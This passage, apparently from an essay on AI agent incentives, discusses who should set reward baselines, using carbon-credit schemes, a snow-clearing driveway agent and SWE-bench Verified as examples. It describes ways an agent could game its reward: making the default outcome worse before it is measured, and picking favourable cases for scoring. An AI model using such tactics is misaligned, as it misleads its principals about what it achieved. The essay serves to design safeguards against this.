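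These plants did destroy the gas, but they had made the default course worse in order to be paid for improving it, much as Armstrong's robot changed its own options to lower its penalty. A driveway agent paid by the inch could do the same by shovelling the neighbour's snow onto the drive before it starts. If the do-nothing run began after that, the agent would get credit for clearing the whole pile. The judge therefore has to start the comparison before the agent could influence what it will be paid for. That means using a factory's output from before the scheme began, or the code as it stood before a coding agent had access, so that the agent gets no credit for repairing bugs it introduced.

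### Who should set the baseline

In carbon markets, a project's developer typically prepares the baseline under the scheme's rules and pays the auditor who checks it, so both have a reason to prefer a high baseline. Whoever earns the credit should therefore not set the baseline. Chen's rule for insuring AI agents, that a contract must fix every default in advance, partly follows this principle, but an operator who drafts the contract can still choose defaults that make the agent's results look better. It is safer for the principal, or someone the principal pays, to choose the baseline and carry out the do-nothing run.

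One objection to independent baselines is that they are expensive and can still be wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks to produce the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and discarded 68 per cent of them. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches. A forest is harder to judge than a patch, since nobody can observe the same forest both with and without the project, and the estimate depends on which other forests the assessor picks for comparison. For a small project, a careful assessment could cost more than the credits are worth.

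A baseline that is right on average can still give an agent credit for outcomes it didn't cause. Suppose a clear driveway is worth 10 and a snowy one 0, and the owner correctly estimates that doing nothing on a mild afternoon is worth 8 on average. The owner scores the agent on the difference, which is 2 for a clear driveway and −8 for a snowy one. An agent that did nothing every mild afternoon would average zero. But if the agent can choose which afternoons count, and its forecast is better than the owner's, it will choose only those when the sun is sure to melt the snow. It then scores 2 each time without doing anything. The owner can prevent this by choosing which afternoons count, but not by estimating the 8 more carefully.

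These objections are good reasons to match the effort to the stakes, but weaker reasons to let the agent supply the baseline, because its errors will tend to favour the agent, while an independent assessor's need not favour anyone. For most software benchmarks, a do-nothing run also takes little effort, since it needs no language model. The driveway's owner can keep the agent indoors on a few mild afternoons, chosen at random so that the agent can't pick them. Staying indoors is slightly better on such afternoons, so the owner would lose nothing by running the test.
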